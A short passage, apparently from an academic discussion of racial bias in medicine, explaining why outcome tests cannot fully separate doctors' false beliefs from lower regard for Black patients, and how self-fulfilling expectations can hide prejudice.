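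Outcome data therefore resolve only part of the ambiguity left by inferred rewards. They can help show whether a difference in treatment reflects a true or a false belief about benefit, but not whether it reflects a false belief or a lower regard for the patient.

Doctors may still be at fault even if they are right that a treatment will help Black patients less. The Institute of Medicine's chapter describes how doctors who expect Black patients not to follow treatment may put less effort into their care, which leads those patients to follow it less. The treatment then helps them less, and an outcome test would find no prejudice, even though the doctors' expectations caused the difference.
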